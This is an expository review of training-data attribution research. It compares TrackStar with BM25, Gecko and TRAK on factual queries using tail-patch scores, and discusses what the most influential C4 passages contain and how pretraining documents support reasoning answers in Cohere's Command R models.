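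Later papers use the name "tail-patch score" for somewhat different measures. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines it as the change in log probability after one step on all the top passages together. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% count equally in Chang and colleagues' version, but on a logarithmic scale the first counts about 35 times as much. Tail-patch scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

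### BM25 finds the statements, TrackStar moves the model

These are the results for the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences:

| Source of the sentences | Tail-patch | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90% | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| Labelled true sentences | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | +0.41% | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | +0.31% | 0.620 | 0.794 |
| TRAK | −0.02% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

BM25 and Gecko put a labelled sentence in the top ten for more than three quarters of the facts, and TrackStar did so for about half. Yet TrackStar's sentences had 2.2 times the effect of BM25's and 1.7 times the effect of the labelled sentences, which all state the fact. The comparison with the labelled sentences is the most informative in the experiment, because it doesn't depend on how well BM25 or Gecko searches.

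The search through C4 gave an even larger difference in influence:

| Source of the passages | Tail-patch | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +2.11% | 0.338 | 0.515 |
| Gradient cosine | +1.95% | 0.252 | 0.393 |
| BM25 | +0.83% | 0.687 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | +0.54% | 0.636 | 0.826 |
| Gradient dot product | +0.04% | 0.003 | 0.015 |

The "gradient dot product" is TrackStar without the R correction or scaling to equal length. The "gradient cosine" leaves out only the R correction. This table has no row for true statements because nobody knows which of the 365 million passages state each fact.

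The grading probably favored BM25 somewhat in both searches. The T-REx labels came partly from string matching. If a Wikipedia summary was already labelled with a fact, any sentence in it that named both entities counted as stating the fact, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the labels slightly toward shared words. On C4, the classifier's misses may have lowered TrackStar's score more than BM25's. If 11% of the passages it marked as non-entailing did entail the fact, and these errors fell at random, a list of ten such passages would contain at least one that entailed the fact 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰). TrackStar has many more lists with no passage marked as entailing, so correcting the errors would raise its score more. Real errors probably cluster on certain facts, so the effect should be smaller, but TrackStar's recall on C4 may still be well above the reported 0.515.

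The compression also hurt TrackStar's results. For the two smaller models, both MRR and tail-patch scores had nearly stopped improving by 65,536 dimensions. For the largest model they were still rising, but Chang and colleagues didn't have enough memory to use more dimensions. Some of the gap in MRR therefore comes from the limits of the method, and better estimates of the same gradients would shrink it.

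### What each correction contributed

Chang and colleagues repeated the search through the Wikipedia sentences with some of the corrections removed. Several of these reduced versions resemble earlier methods.

| Division by √V | R correction | Equal length | MRR | Tail-patch | Close to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | No | 0.064 | +0.35% | TracIn with one checkpoint |
| No | None | Yes | 0.266 | +0.65% | |
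| No | R_train | Yes | 0.290 | +0.85% | LoGra |
| Yes | None | Yes | 0.300 | +0.71% | Akyürek and colleagues' TracIn |
| Yes | R_train | Yes | 0.295 | +0.87% | |
| Yes | Mixed | Yes | 0.365 | +0.90% | TrackStar itself |

Scaling the gradients to equal length made the biggest difference to MRR, quadrupling it, and nearly doubled the tail-patch score. The effect was even greater on C4, because without scaling, long, irrelevant passages filled the top of the ranking. The mixed R raised MRR by about a quarter, from 0.295 to 0.365, but raised the tail-patch score only from +0.87% to +0.90%. So a method can become much better at finding statements of a fact while the passages it returns have almost the same effect on the model as before.

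Scaling the gradients to equal length improved the tail-patch score. This wasn't obvious in advance, because scaling lowers the rank of passages that affect the model's loss on nearly everything, and such passages should also affect the answer to the query. Chang and colleagues infer that the corrections mainly remove noise. This is plausible for the projection step, because its error grows with the size of the gradients, so among 365 million passages, some with very large gradients will get a high dot product by chance.

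TRAK did far worse than any of these versions. The larger pool of candidates cut its MRR from 0.401 to 0.001, and two details of the method explain much of its poor performance. TRAK doesn't scale gradients to equal length. It also multiplies a passage's score by a single factor, 1 − p, with p averaged over all the passage's tokens. That works when the output is a single label, as in classification, but some tokens in a sentence are easier to predict than others, so each needs its own factor. A version with token-level factors had an MRR of 0.122.

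The tables contain no results for randomly chosen sentences, but TRAK's sentences can serve as a rough baseline. They almost never stated the fact, and their tail-patch score was −0.02%. One training step on an irrelevant sentence therefore seems to barely change the answer's probability, so scores of +0.41% and +0.90% reflect something about the sentences that produced them.

### Other prompts, shorter lists and wrong answers

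The result might have depended on the wording of the prompts, so Chang and colleagues wrote two more sets. One was shorter and ended without a colon ("[name] was born in"), and the other moved the name away from the beginning ("The birthplace of [name] is"). On these sets, TrackStar's tail-patch scores were +1.16% and +0.79%, against +0.57% and +0.22% for BM25. With both sets, BM25's MRR was still about twice TrackStar's.

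TrackStar also led when only the top sentence counted, with +1.90% against +0.81% for BM25, +0.94% for Gecko and +0.89% for the labelled sentences. Its lead over BM25 with ten sentences might partly reflect the length of the list. A fact has only a few labelled sentences, so most of the ten that BM25 retrieves don't state it, and these could lower BM25's average.

The last check separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. For both groups, the search was for sources of the correct answer.

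| Source of the sentences | Tail-patch, model right | Tail-patch, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled true sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25 | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| Gecko | +0.21% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | +0.69% | +1.42% |

TrackStar's sentences had more effect than the labelled ones in both columns, 2.2 times as much when the model was right but only 1.3 times as much when it was wrong. If the model hasn't learned a fact yet, a plain statement of it has nearly as much effect as TrackStar's choices. The model got about 71% of the facts in the sample right, so the overall gap is larger than it would be in a sample of unfamiliar facts.

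### A test that resembles the method

The tail-patch score is the result of a gradient step, and gradient methods are good at predicting the results of gradient steps. In ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, one step on passage z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). To a first approximation, the loss on query q then changes by

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so the probability rises most when this dot product is largest. TrackStar ranks passages by a corrected version of the same dot product, while BM25 ranks them by shared words. TrackStar therefore has a built-in advantage in this test. BM25 has one in the other test, because a sentence that states a fact usually contains the names in the prompt.

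Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that this applies to gradient methods in general. They trained a finished model further with and without a given example, averaged the difference over 100 random orderings of the data, and compared it with the methods' scores. Simple gradient similarity matched the measured differences best at the beginning and became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions kept their accuracy for longer, but it was never as high. Agreement was low throughout for the study's image and text classifiers. TrackStar's lead was measured after one training step, the shortest further training possible, so it may not last over a thousand steps.

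This advantage affects which passages TrackStar selects, but it doesn't distort the measurement, because Chang and colleagues trained the model on each passage and recorded the new probability. If a set of sentences raises the probability more than true statements of the fact do, that effect is real no matter how the sentences were found. Comparing gradients also doesn't guarantee success. On C4, the gradient dot product scored only +0.04%, compared with +0.83% for BM25.

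In a different set-up, BM25 beat TrackStar on influence too. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and prompted it to write 25 sentences. They took one training step on the top ten passages for each sentence and measured the percentage change in the sentence's probability. The change was 57.0% for BM25's passages, 8.9% for TrackStar's and 8.8% for random ones. Their own gradient-based method reached 77.7%. It briefly trains one copy of the model toward the sentence and another away from it, then ranks passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

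Several differences could explain why TrackStar did worse than BM25. Berdoz and colleagues counted a fall in probability as influence just as much as a rise, and they used TrackStar without the mixed R. Their targets were also whole sentences instead of one short answer, which favors word matching because a passage with the same phrases could raise the probability of many words at once. Since TrackStar did no better than chance, the experiment mostly shows that this version of it didn't work on this small model. But it also shows that a gradient-based method can do worse than word matching even in a test based on a gradient step.

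*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tail-patch scores agree with retraining. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of a dataset, five times each, and checked how well each method's scores predicted the models' outputs. The methods that predicted retraining better also tended to have higher tail-patch scores, which supports using tail-patching where retraining would take too much compute. But RepSim, the only method that doesn't use gradients, was furthest from this trend. Li and colleagues suspect that it can't identify the examples that would produce the largest updates in a tail-patch step. BM25 and Gecko don't use gradients either, so the agreement is least certain for the comparison that Chang and colleagues made.

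TrackStar predicted the results of retraining only moderately well in this experiment. Its best rank correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.39 for EK-FAC and 0.06 for the plain dot product. A plausible ranking can also be inaccurate. In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), dot products of gradients from a single point in training scored arithmetic text as helpful and web text as harmful, but these scores did not match the results of retraining.

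### Past influence and present usefulness

Even a perfect tail-patch score would measure the effect of adding a passage now, not the effect of having trained on it earlier. Wei and colleagues argue that someone who has only the finished model can measure how sensitive it is to an example but can't determine what the example contributed during training. A passage that taught the model Carleton's location could get a low tail-patch score because the model had already learned the fact from it. Consistent with this, the labelled sentences had an effect more than three times as large for facts the model got wrong than for facts it got right.

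*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, November 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, draws the same distinction from the point of view of a developer choosing training data. Text that helped build an ability may add little once the model has it, and text that did little earlier may become useful once the model has learned enough to use it. The paper concludes that the passages that were most influential in the past shouldn't automatically get the most weight in future training. Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data are different actions, and an estimate for one doesn't carry over to the others.

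Matlin and colleagues define the value of a change to the data as the change it causes in some measure of the model, given the model's current parameters, the rest of the data mixture and the remaining training budget. The tail-patch score is a special case in which the measure is the probability of one answer, the change is one extra passage, the parameters are those of the finished model, and the budget is a single step. On this view, the score is evidence about how useful the passage is now, in a very narrow sense. Evidence about its past influence would have to come from another source, such as a removal test.

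They still think influence estimates are worth computing during pretraining, because these can reveal what kinds of text help a model. Developers could turn such a finding into a rule for selecting new text and test the rule on a corpus that wasn't used to find it. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if these rules don't beat simpler filters at the same total cost, including the cost of finding the rules. Their main example, an experiment on toxic output by Coalson and colleagues, shows why testing is necessary. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten only when the researchers acted on small clusters of tokens instead of whole documents.

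Like the 2023 removal test, the tail-patch score does not measure side effects. A passage that makes the model more likely to answer "USA" for any college, even one in Canada, might get the same score on the Carleton query as a passage that teaches only Carleton's location. A researcher could tell the two passages apart by taking the same training step on each and checking the model's answers for other colleges.

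### Passages that state the fact and passages that don't

The tables give one average tail-patch score per method. They don't give separate scores for passages that entail the fact and passages that don't, although this would be the most direct way to find out whether entailment affects a passage's influence on the model. On C4, for example, four in ten of TrackStar's passages might entail the fact and score +4.0% on average, while the rest average +0.85%. Statements of the fact would then be by far the most influential passages, and the overall average would be +2.11%, as reported. The overall average would be the same if both kinds of passage averaged +2.11%.

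The published averages allow a rough estimate of the effect of the unlabelled Wikipedia sentences that TrackStar retrieves. A fact has 2.5 labelled sentences on average, so at most about a quarter of TrackStar's ten sentences can be labelled. The ten sentences have an average effect of +0.90%, which adds up to 9.0 percentage points. If all 2.5 labelled sentences are among them, with their usual effect of +0.52%, they account for 1.3 points. The other 7.5 sentences must then account for the remaining 7.7 points, or about +1.0% each, roughly twice the effect of a labelled sentence.

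This estimate may overstate the share of the effect that comes from sentences that don't state the fact, for three reasons. The figure of 2.5 is an average over all of T-REx, while the sample of 5,415 facts contains a larger share of common ones, which probably have more labelled sentences. TrackStar may also pick out the labelled sentences with unusually large effects, and some unlabelled sentences may state the fact in words that the labels missed. These errors would have to be large to eliminate that share, since TrackStar found no labelled sentence in its top ten for half of the facts. A similar estimate for C4 would require knowing how many of its passages state each fact.

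## What the most influential passages in the TrackStar experiment contain

For nearly half of the facts, none of the ten C4 passages that TrackStar ranked highest states the fact. Chang and colleagues found that most passages in these lists name at least part of the subject or the answer, and a few have no visible connection to either. The examples suggest that the model often guesses from a name, a common answer or a related fact, but Chang and colleagues didn't test whether this is why the passages ranked high.

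### Four categories of passage

Chang and colleagues took the top ten passages for each query and sorted them into four categories:

- The passage entails the fact. For the query that Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris, the top passage calls him a French painter born in Paris in 1748.
- It contains both the subject and the answer but doesn't entail the fact.
- It contains only one of them.
- It contains neither.

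The entailment classifier identified the first group, and string matching sorted the rest. Chang and colleagues also counted partial matches, a loose standard that requires a passage to contain only one significant word of a name, such as a surname. For the query that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage is a catalogue entry for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which counts as a partial match because it contains the word "Orchestra".

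For facts whose subject and answer appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages of C4, close to 40% of the top passages entail the fact. Another 40% match at least part of the subject or the answer, and roughly a fifth match neither. The share that entails the fact is far above chance, since at most 1,000 of the 365 million passages name both the subject and the answer, and ten random passages would almost never include a statement of the fact.

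Across all facts, 62% of the top passages contain at least part of the answer. This figure includes the passages that entail the fact and probably some accidental matches, since the word "States" alone counts as a match for "United States".

Partial matches are more common for rare facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may lack information about the particular subject and rely on statistical associations instead, such as those between names and nationalities. Another reason is that few passages state a rare fact. If only three passages in C4 do, other text has to fill at least seven of the ten places, even if TrackStar ranks those three at the top.

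Models do seem to get some facts right without having read them. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mention both entities of each fact. They then fitted a curve for the chance that a model picks the right answer in a multiple-choice test:

chance = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences and α measures how efficiently a model learns from them. With no sentences, the chance is 1 − 0.88, or 12%, whatever the value of α. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the questions have 32 options on average. A random pick among 32 is right about 3% of the time, and more often on questions with fewer options. Christoph and colleagues think the models may have made educated guesses from related facts, but their count may also have missed sentences that state the fact in other words.

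For the most frequent facts, with at least 10,000 co-occurrences, the shares of entailing and matching passages both fall, which is surprising because C4 contains so much more text about them. One of the two explanations Chang and colleagues offer is bad data, because some T-REx "facts" come from matching ordinary nouns. One query is about which country "City" is in, and the labelled answer is Finland. The model's answer was "United States", and the top passage was a page of postal information about the town of Many, Louisiana, or "Many City".

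The other explanation is saturation, which may be why a passage about a Dutch orchestra ranked first for the Munich query. The model probably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany. Once it confidently predicts the words that connect the two, those words add little to a passage's gradient, and the rest of the text largely determines the gradient's direction. TrackStar scales all gradients to the same length, so only their direction affects the score. Ranking the passages again with gradients from earlier in training could test this.

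### The top passage for ten random queries

Chang and colleagues printed the top passage for each of ten randomly sampled queries. These passages give a better idea of a typical result than examples chosen to illustrate a point.

| Query with its answer | Top passage in C4 |
|---|---|
| Thompson River is in Canada | A page about a Thompson River painter who draws on the teachings of the Canadian First Nations |
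| Rachael Ray is a citizen of the United States | A "Snack of the Day" post about her television show |
| Lars Johansson speaks Swedish | A family-history entry for Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849 |
| Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in Paris | An article about Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned a film into GIFs |
| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | A history of Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw |
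| Michel Sardou works as an actor | A report on the stage lighting for his concert tour |
| Ryan Miller is a citizen of the United States | Comments on an ice hockey goalie of that name, mixed with advertising for sports jerseys |
| My Bloody Valentine 3D comes from the United States | A shop page for *My Bloody Valentine* that gives no country |
| Happily Divorced had Fran Drescher in its cast | A celebrity news item that calls her the show's star |
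| Stadium Beyond the Stars is science fiction | A post from a science fiction series called "Beyond the Stars" |

Only the item about Fran Drescher entails the answer. Ten queries are a small sample, but the full results also imply that most top passages don't state the fact. TrackStar's MRR on C4 was 0.338. A fact scores 1 in that average when its top passage entails it, so at most 34% of the facts can have an entailing passage in first place.

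### Common answers and familiar names

A model that knows nothing about a book can still guess that its language is English, because that is the most common answer. Chang and colleagues consider it plausible that passages mentioning an answer strengthen this kind of prior, making the model more likely to produce that answer whatever the subject is. The finding that 62% of the passages match the answer is consistent with this.

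Names can support a more specific guess. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of the professor Alemayehu Mariam, which repeatedly mentions his writing on Ethiopia but never mentions Addis Ababa. The second passage is a one-line comment on a song, under a title that contains "Addis Ababa" and the name Alemayehu Eshete. Neither passage mentions Shumye. Together they could help a model associate the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia and its capital, and so guess Addis Ababa, which happens to be right. The passages about Lars Johan Larsson and Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who share first names with the people in the queries, could work the same way.

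*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that models guess like this. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models incomplete sentences about people with invented names, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They kept an answer only if it was among the model's top three guesses for at least five wordings of the same question. The models still gave thousands of such answers. Some were based on the name, as when a model gives South Korea as Kye Ji-Su's country of citizenship. Others were based on the wording, because "was born in" can lead a model to say "London" whoever the person is.

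Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on cues of this kind. So a correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the fact, and the training text that led to it may not state the fact. But these experiments didn't trace the guesses to training passages, so they can't confirm that the biography of Alemayehu Mariam contributed to any of them.

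### The same relation, and facts one step away

The Gerlaw City passage names neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney, so by the wording of the four categories it belongs with the passages that match nothing. But like the query, it concerns a place whose name contains the surname of the person it was named after. A model that had read many such sentences could work out "Disney" from "Disneyland" without reading anything about the park. This fits Chang and colleagues' view that some passages strengthen priors about a type of relation, though they don't discuss how this passage might help.

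TrackStar's mixed R correction was meant to reduce matches on the prompts' shared wording, so without it, passages with the right relation but the wrong subject might be even more common near the top of the ranking.

Some passages state a different fact from which the answer can be inferred in one more step. For example, for the query that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch, the top passage states that he was born in Amsterdam and had ancestors from the Netherlands. This doesn't entail the answer, but a reader who knows that people in Amsterdam usually speak Dutch would take it as good evidence. Park and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might combine facts in this way.

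The van Scheltema passage contains the subject's name but not the answer, "Dutch". The post about Rachael Ray's snack is in the same category, although it gives almost no reason to think she is American. The categories therefore show which words a passage shares with the query, but not how well the passage supports the answer. Some of the roughly 60% of passages that don't entail a moderately frequent fact may be nearly as informative as a direct statement.

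### How partial evidence can add up

A model could answer correctly by combining several passages that are each inadequate. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes something similar inside Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The study measured how individual parts of the network changed the scores of possible next words after prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some parts raised the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others raised the scores of country names, such as "Italy" and "Spain", largely regardless of the subject. Both kinds raised the score of "Italy", and their sum was often enough to make it the answer when neither contribution was enough alone.

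Chughtai and colleagues studied parts of a network, not training passages. But if a model adds up separate contributions from the subject and the relation, it could have learned the two from different passages.

The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so 0 means 50% and negative numbers mean less than 50%. In this invented example, an answer starts at log-odds of −4, the person's name adds 3, and the relation adds 1.

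| Evidence the model uses | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither name nor relation | −4 | 2% |
| Relation only | −3 | 5% |
| Name only | −1 | 27% |
| Name and relation | 0 | 50% |

The relation raises the probability by only 3 percentage points when the model has no other evidence, but by 23 points when it also recognizes the name. A passage about the relation could therefore have a small tail-patch score for one query and a large one for another, depending on what the model has already learned. When the probability is already 98%, adding 1 to the log-odds raises it by only about one point. A training step on one passage would usually change the log-odds by much less than 1, but the same pattern would hold.

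The same addition can produce a confident error, because the name Lars Johansson would shift the prediction toward "Swedish" just as much if the man had grown up in Minnesota and spoke only English.

### Irrelevant and repetitive text

A few top passages seem unrelated to the query. For the query that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top-ranked passage was the listing for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues call this result irrelevant and say such cases are relatively few.

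In these few cases, the passage is often long or repetitive and may repeat the answer many times. When the model wrongly said that *Présent* is in English (the right answer is French), the third passage was a web page that repeatedly states that an entry is available only in English and other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many slightly relevant sentences can add up to a high score, because a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.

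Scaling gradients to equal length doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose a web page has 25 sentences whose gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions. One sentence states the fact, and its gradient has a similarity of 0.8 with the query's, while the other 24 have a similarity of zero. The sum of the 25 gradients is only √25 = 5 times as long as each one, so the page scores 0.8/5 = 0.16. Another page repeats one vaguely related sentence 25 times, with a similarity of 0.3. Its gradients all point in the same direction, so the page still scores 0.3 and ranks above the first. The example is invented and idealized, but it shows how a page that clearly states a fact can rank below a page of boilerplate if the statement is part of a long, varied text.

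If this happens often, some of the gap between attribution and influence comes only from comparing whole passages. The sentence that states the fact might be very influential if the model trained on it alone. Scoring sentences separately would reduce the problem, but text that doesn't entail the fact would probably still rank high. Sindlinger and colleagues scored single sentences with a different gradient method and found that 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of a fact's entities.

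### Counts and explanations

The shares in the four categories are measurements, although errors by the classifier and the string matching affect them. Chang and colleagues present their explanations for particular rankings as guesses, and they say it isn't clear why partial matches sometimes score higher than passages that entail the fact.

Editing the passages would test this directly. A researcher could replace "Alemayehu" with a name from another country in the professor's biography, leave the rest unchanged, and recompute the score. If the name was responsible, the score should fall sharply. If the score barely changed, the references to Ethiopia or some accidental feature of the text would be a better explanation. The researcher could also take one training step on each version and see which raised the probability of "Addis Ababa" more. Chang and colleagues report no tests of this kind.

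### Where wrong answers come from

The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. For each of these, Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar again with the model's wrong answer as the target, to see where the mistake might have come from. If false statements in C4 were the main cause, the top passages should often entail the wrong answer.

For 28.5% of the queries, at least one of the top ten passages supported an answer that the model gave but T-REx did not list. These passages made up only 7.1% of all the top-ten passages, or about two and a half for each of the roughly 450 queries that had any. Many of them supported answers that are also right. The model's answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was actor, while T-REx lists comedian, and he is both. Its answer for the location of Victoria Park was the United Kingdom, while the labelled answer was Australia, and both countries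 have a Victoria Park.

When Chang and colleagues later prepared the wrong answers for publication, they removed clearly ambiguous facts and answers that didn't follow the prompt's format. This left 966, so about 39% of the supposed errors were unsuitable for studying real mistakes. The classifier may also have inflated the 28.5% figure. Random errors on 3% of passages would put at least one false match in about 26% of the lists, though real errors are probably less evenly spread.

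Partial matches were much more common than entailing passages. Chang and colleagues infer that when the model is wrong, it is often guessing from incomplete information. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a separate study, gives an example that fits this explanation. A model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve, and it wrongly named the Association for Computing Machinery. The study measured how strongly the terms co-occur using Jaccard similarity, the number of texts that contain both terms divided by the number that contain either. "Computer scientist" had a similarity of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name had a similarity of only 0.0006 with the wrong answer. The model seems to have answered for a typical computer scientist, though co-occurrence counts can't prove that.

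Models also make mistakes when the right answer is in the text. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that C4 commonly contains the right school for senators whose education Llama models got wrong. In another task, about pairs of people, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so little text could have supported the models' false claims.

An engineer looking for a false statement to delete will therefore often not find one near the top of TrackStar's list. C4 may still contain one elsewhere, since Chang and colleagues looked only at the top ten passages. Deleting the partial matches might weaken the association behind a wrong guess, but it could also prevent correct guesses, such as the one about Alemayehu Shumye.

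## Factual and reasoning questions put to Cohere's 7B and 35B models

A training document can also influence an answer by explaining how to work it out. Few web pages give the slope of the line through the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), but many give the formula for a slope. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the pretraining documents that influence answers to such questions with those that influence factual answers. The most influential documents often contained the answer when the question was factual, but almost never when it was mathematical. Many of the most influential documents for mathematical questions showed how to solve that kind of problem.

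The study used two of Cohere's 2024 models, the versions of Command R with 7 billion (7B) and 35 billion (35B) parameters. Ruis and colleagues presented it at ICLR in April 2025. Many people suspected at the time that language models solve reasoning problems by retrieving a memorized answer to each step and patching the steps together. Laura Ruis, the first author, had expected to confirm this, according to the team's blog post about the study.

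### The questions, the documents and the search for answers

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's tallest mountain is, and got half of them right. It also answered 40 reasoning questions, from types of problem on which it scored at least 80%. For 20 of these, both models calculated the slopes of the same lines. For the other 20, the 7B model did two-step calculations and the 35B model solved linear equations. For (7 − 4) × 7, the 7B model wrote 7 − 4 = 3 and then 3 × 7 = 21. A model that could only retrieve answers would need to have memorized both steps.

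Ruis and colleagues didn't have the compute to rank the whole pretraining corpus, so they sampled six documents from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They used EK-FAC influence functions to estimate how adding a document to the training data would change the log probability of the model's completion, including the intermediate steps. They divided this change by the completion's information content, −log p, to make long solutions comparable with short answers.

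For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 highest-ranked documents, the top 0.01% of the sample, for answers. A larger Cohere model, Command R+, flagged possible answers, which the researchers checked by hand. The steps for a reasoning question could come from different documents, so one document containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21 together counted as an answer.

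| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

These rates cover only questions the model got right, so they rest on small numbers (11 and 6 of 20 factual questions, and 2 of 27 reasoning questions for the 7B model). The two factual rates are not comparable, because the models shared only 16 of their 40 factual questions. The 35B model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

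### Answers that were in the sample but not near the top

Ruis and colleagues checked whether the answers to the reasoning questions were missing from the sample. They searched part of the 5 million documents for answers to the factual questions and to individual reasoning steps, then looked up where those documents ranked.

| What the documents contain | Documents found | Of these, in the top 0.02% |
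|---|---|---|
| Answers to reasoning steps, 7B | 43 | 9 |
| Factual answers, 7B | 73 | 35 |
| Answers to reasoning steps, 35B | 7 | 4 |
| Factual answers, 35B | 17 | 15 |

For the 7B model, about half of the documents with factual answers ranked near the top, but only a fifth of those with answers to reasoning steps did. The 35B results point in the same direction, though seven documents are too few to support a firm conclusion. Every share in the last column is probably too high, because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest.

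One more reasoning question had a complete answer in the sample, split between documents ranked 896,542 and 4,997,351. The second is so close to the bottom that adding it should make the model's answer less likely. Other answers ranked much closer to the cutoff. A document with a long list of sums, including 5 + 4 = 9, ranked 2,140th, in the top 0.05%, for a question that needs that step.

A document that contains a needed step may still rank high for another reason. The second-ranked document for (5 − 3) × 12 is a set of worked exercises on the order of operations, one of which includes 5 − 3 = 2. But it is also in the top ten for 10 of the other 19 arithmetic questions, most of which don't need that step. By contrast, a pest-control company's article on houseflies ranked sixth for the question of what a housefly larva is called and wasn't in the top ten for any other question.

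### Documents that influence many questions in the same way

Each question has a list of 5 million scores, one for every document in the sample. Ruis and colleagues compared these lists in pairs using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the scores have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. If a model learned a general method from certain documents, those documents should influence its answers to every question that needs the method, whatever numbers the question contains.

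The correlation between two slope questions averaged 0.32 for the 7B model. Between two factual questions, it was 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. There was also mostly no correlation between reasoning questions of different types, so the study found no sign that documents about one type of problem help with another.

The reasoning questions also resemble each other more than the factual ones do, which could produce a correlation without any shared method. Ruis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 20 control questions per model that look similar but require no reasoning or recall. One control question gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the scores of the real slope questions.

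Some pairs of control questions correlated at up to 0.38, so a moderate correlation doesn't prove that two questions share a method. For a stricter comparison, the researchers found the highest correlation between any question of a given type and any question outside that type, then counted how many pairs within the type exceeded that value.

| Type of question | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
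|---|---|
| Slopes, 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes, 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic, 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations, 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Factual, 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Factual, 35B | 0 of 780 |

Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations. This fits how Command R+ labelled the top 500 documents for these questions, most often as text that contains linear equations but doesn't solve them.

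The control questions make it unlikely that the slope results come only from words such as "slope" and "line", but they are less good at ruling out the layout of the solution as a cause. Two slope questions whose completions were identical except for the numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair had the same answer, −22, but one solution had fewer line breaks, and the correlation was 0.55. Since the influence scores cover the whole completion, two solutions that share almost all their words should have similar gradients even if the model looked up every number. The completions for the control questions were mostly shorter and less alike. A better control would give the model all the results in the prompt, so that it only had to write out the full solution in the usual layout.

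A second finding has a similar weakness. Per unit of information, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and their influence varied less between questions. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models rely less on each document when they reason. But influence was also high and variable for the control questions, whose answers are in the prompt, so high and variable influence isn't a reliable sign that a model is recalling something from training.

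### How a document can support an answer it doesn't contain

The slope questions give the clearest examples of what the models may have learned from. Documents that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. There were 20 different documents of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with formulas. One contains a JavaScript function that computes

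m = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

For the points (90, 20) and (94, 64), this gives (64 − 20) / (94 − 90) = 44 / 4 = 11. The function contains none of these numbers, but a reader could answer the question by following it. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. It can come from a general description of a method or from a worked example with other numbers.

The slope formula leads to a different answer for each pair of points, and to the right one if the model applies it correctly, whereas a partial match such as the biography of Alemayehu Mariam could push a model toward Ethiopia for anyone of that name. The formula logically entails that the slope is 11, but a search for documents that state the answer would still miss it. A reader checking the answer would probably learn more from the formula than from a page that only gives the number.

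Code seems to matter for reasoning more generally. For the 7B model, text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange was about 50 times as common among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions as in the training data. For the 35B model, it was 62 times as common. For factual questions, Wikipedia was five to six times as common. But code and StackExchange were also far more common than expected among the documents with the most negative influence, and in the rankings for control questions that required no reasoning. So code seems to strongly affect this kind of output, but the counts don't show that the effect is helpful overall.

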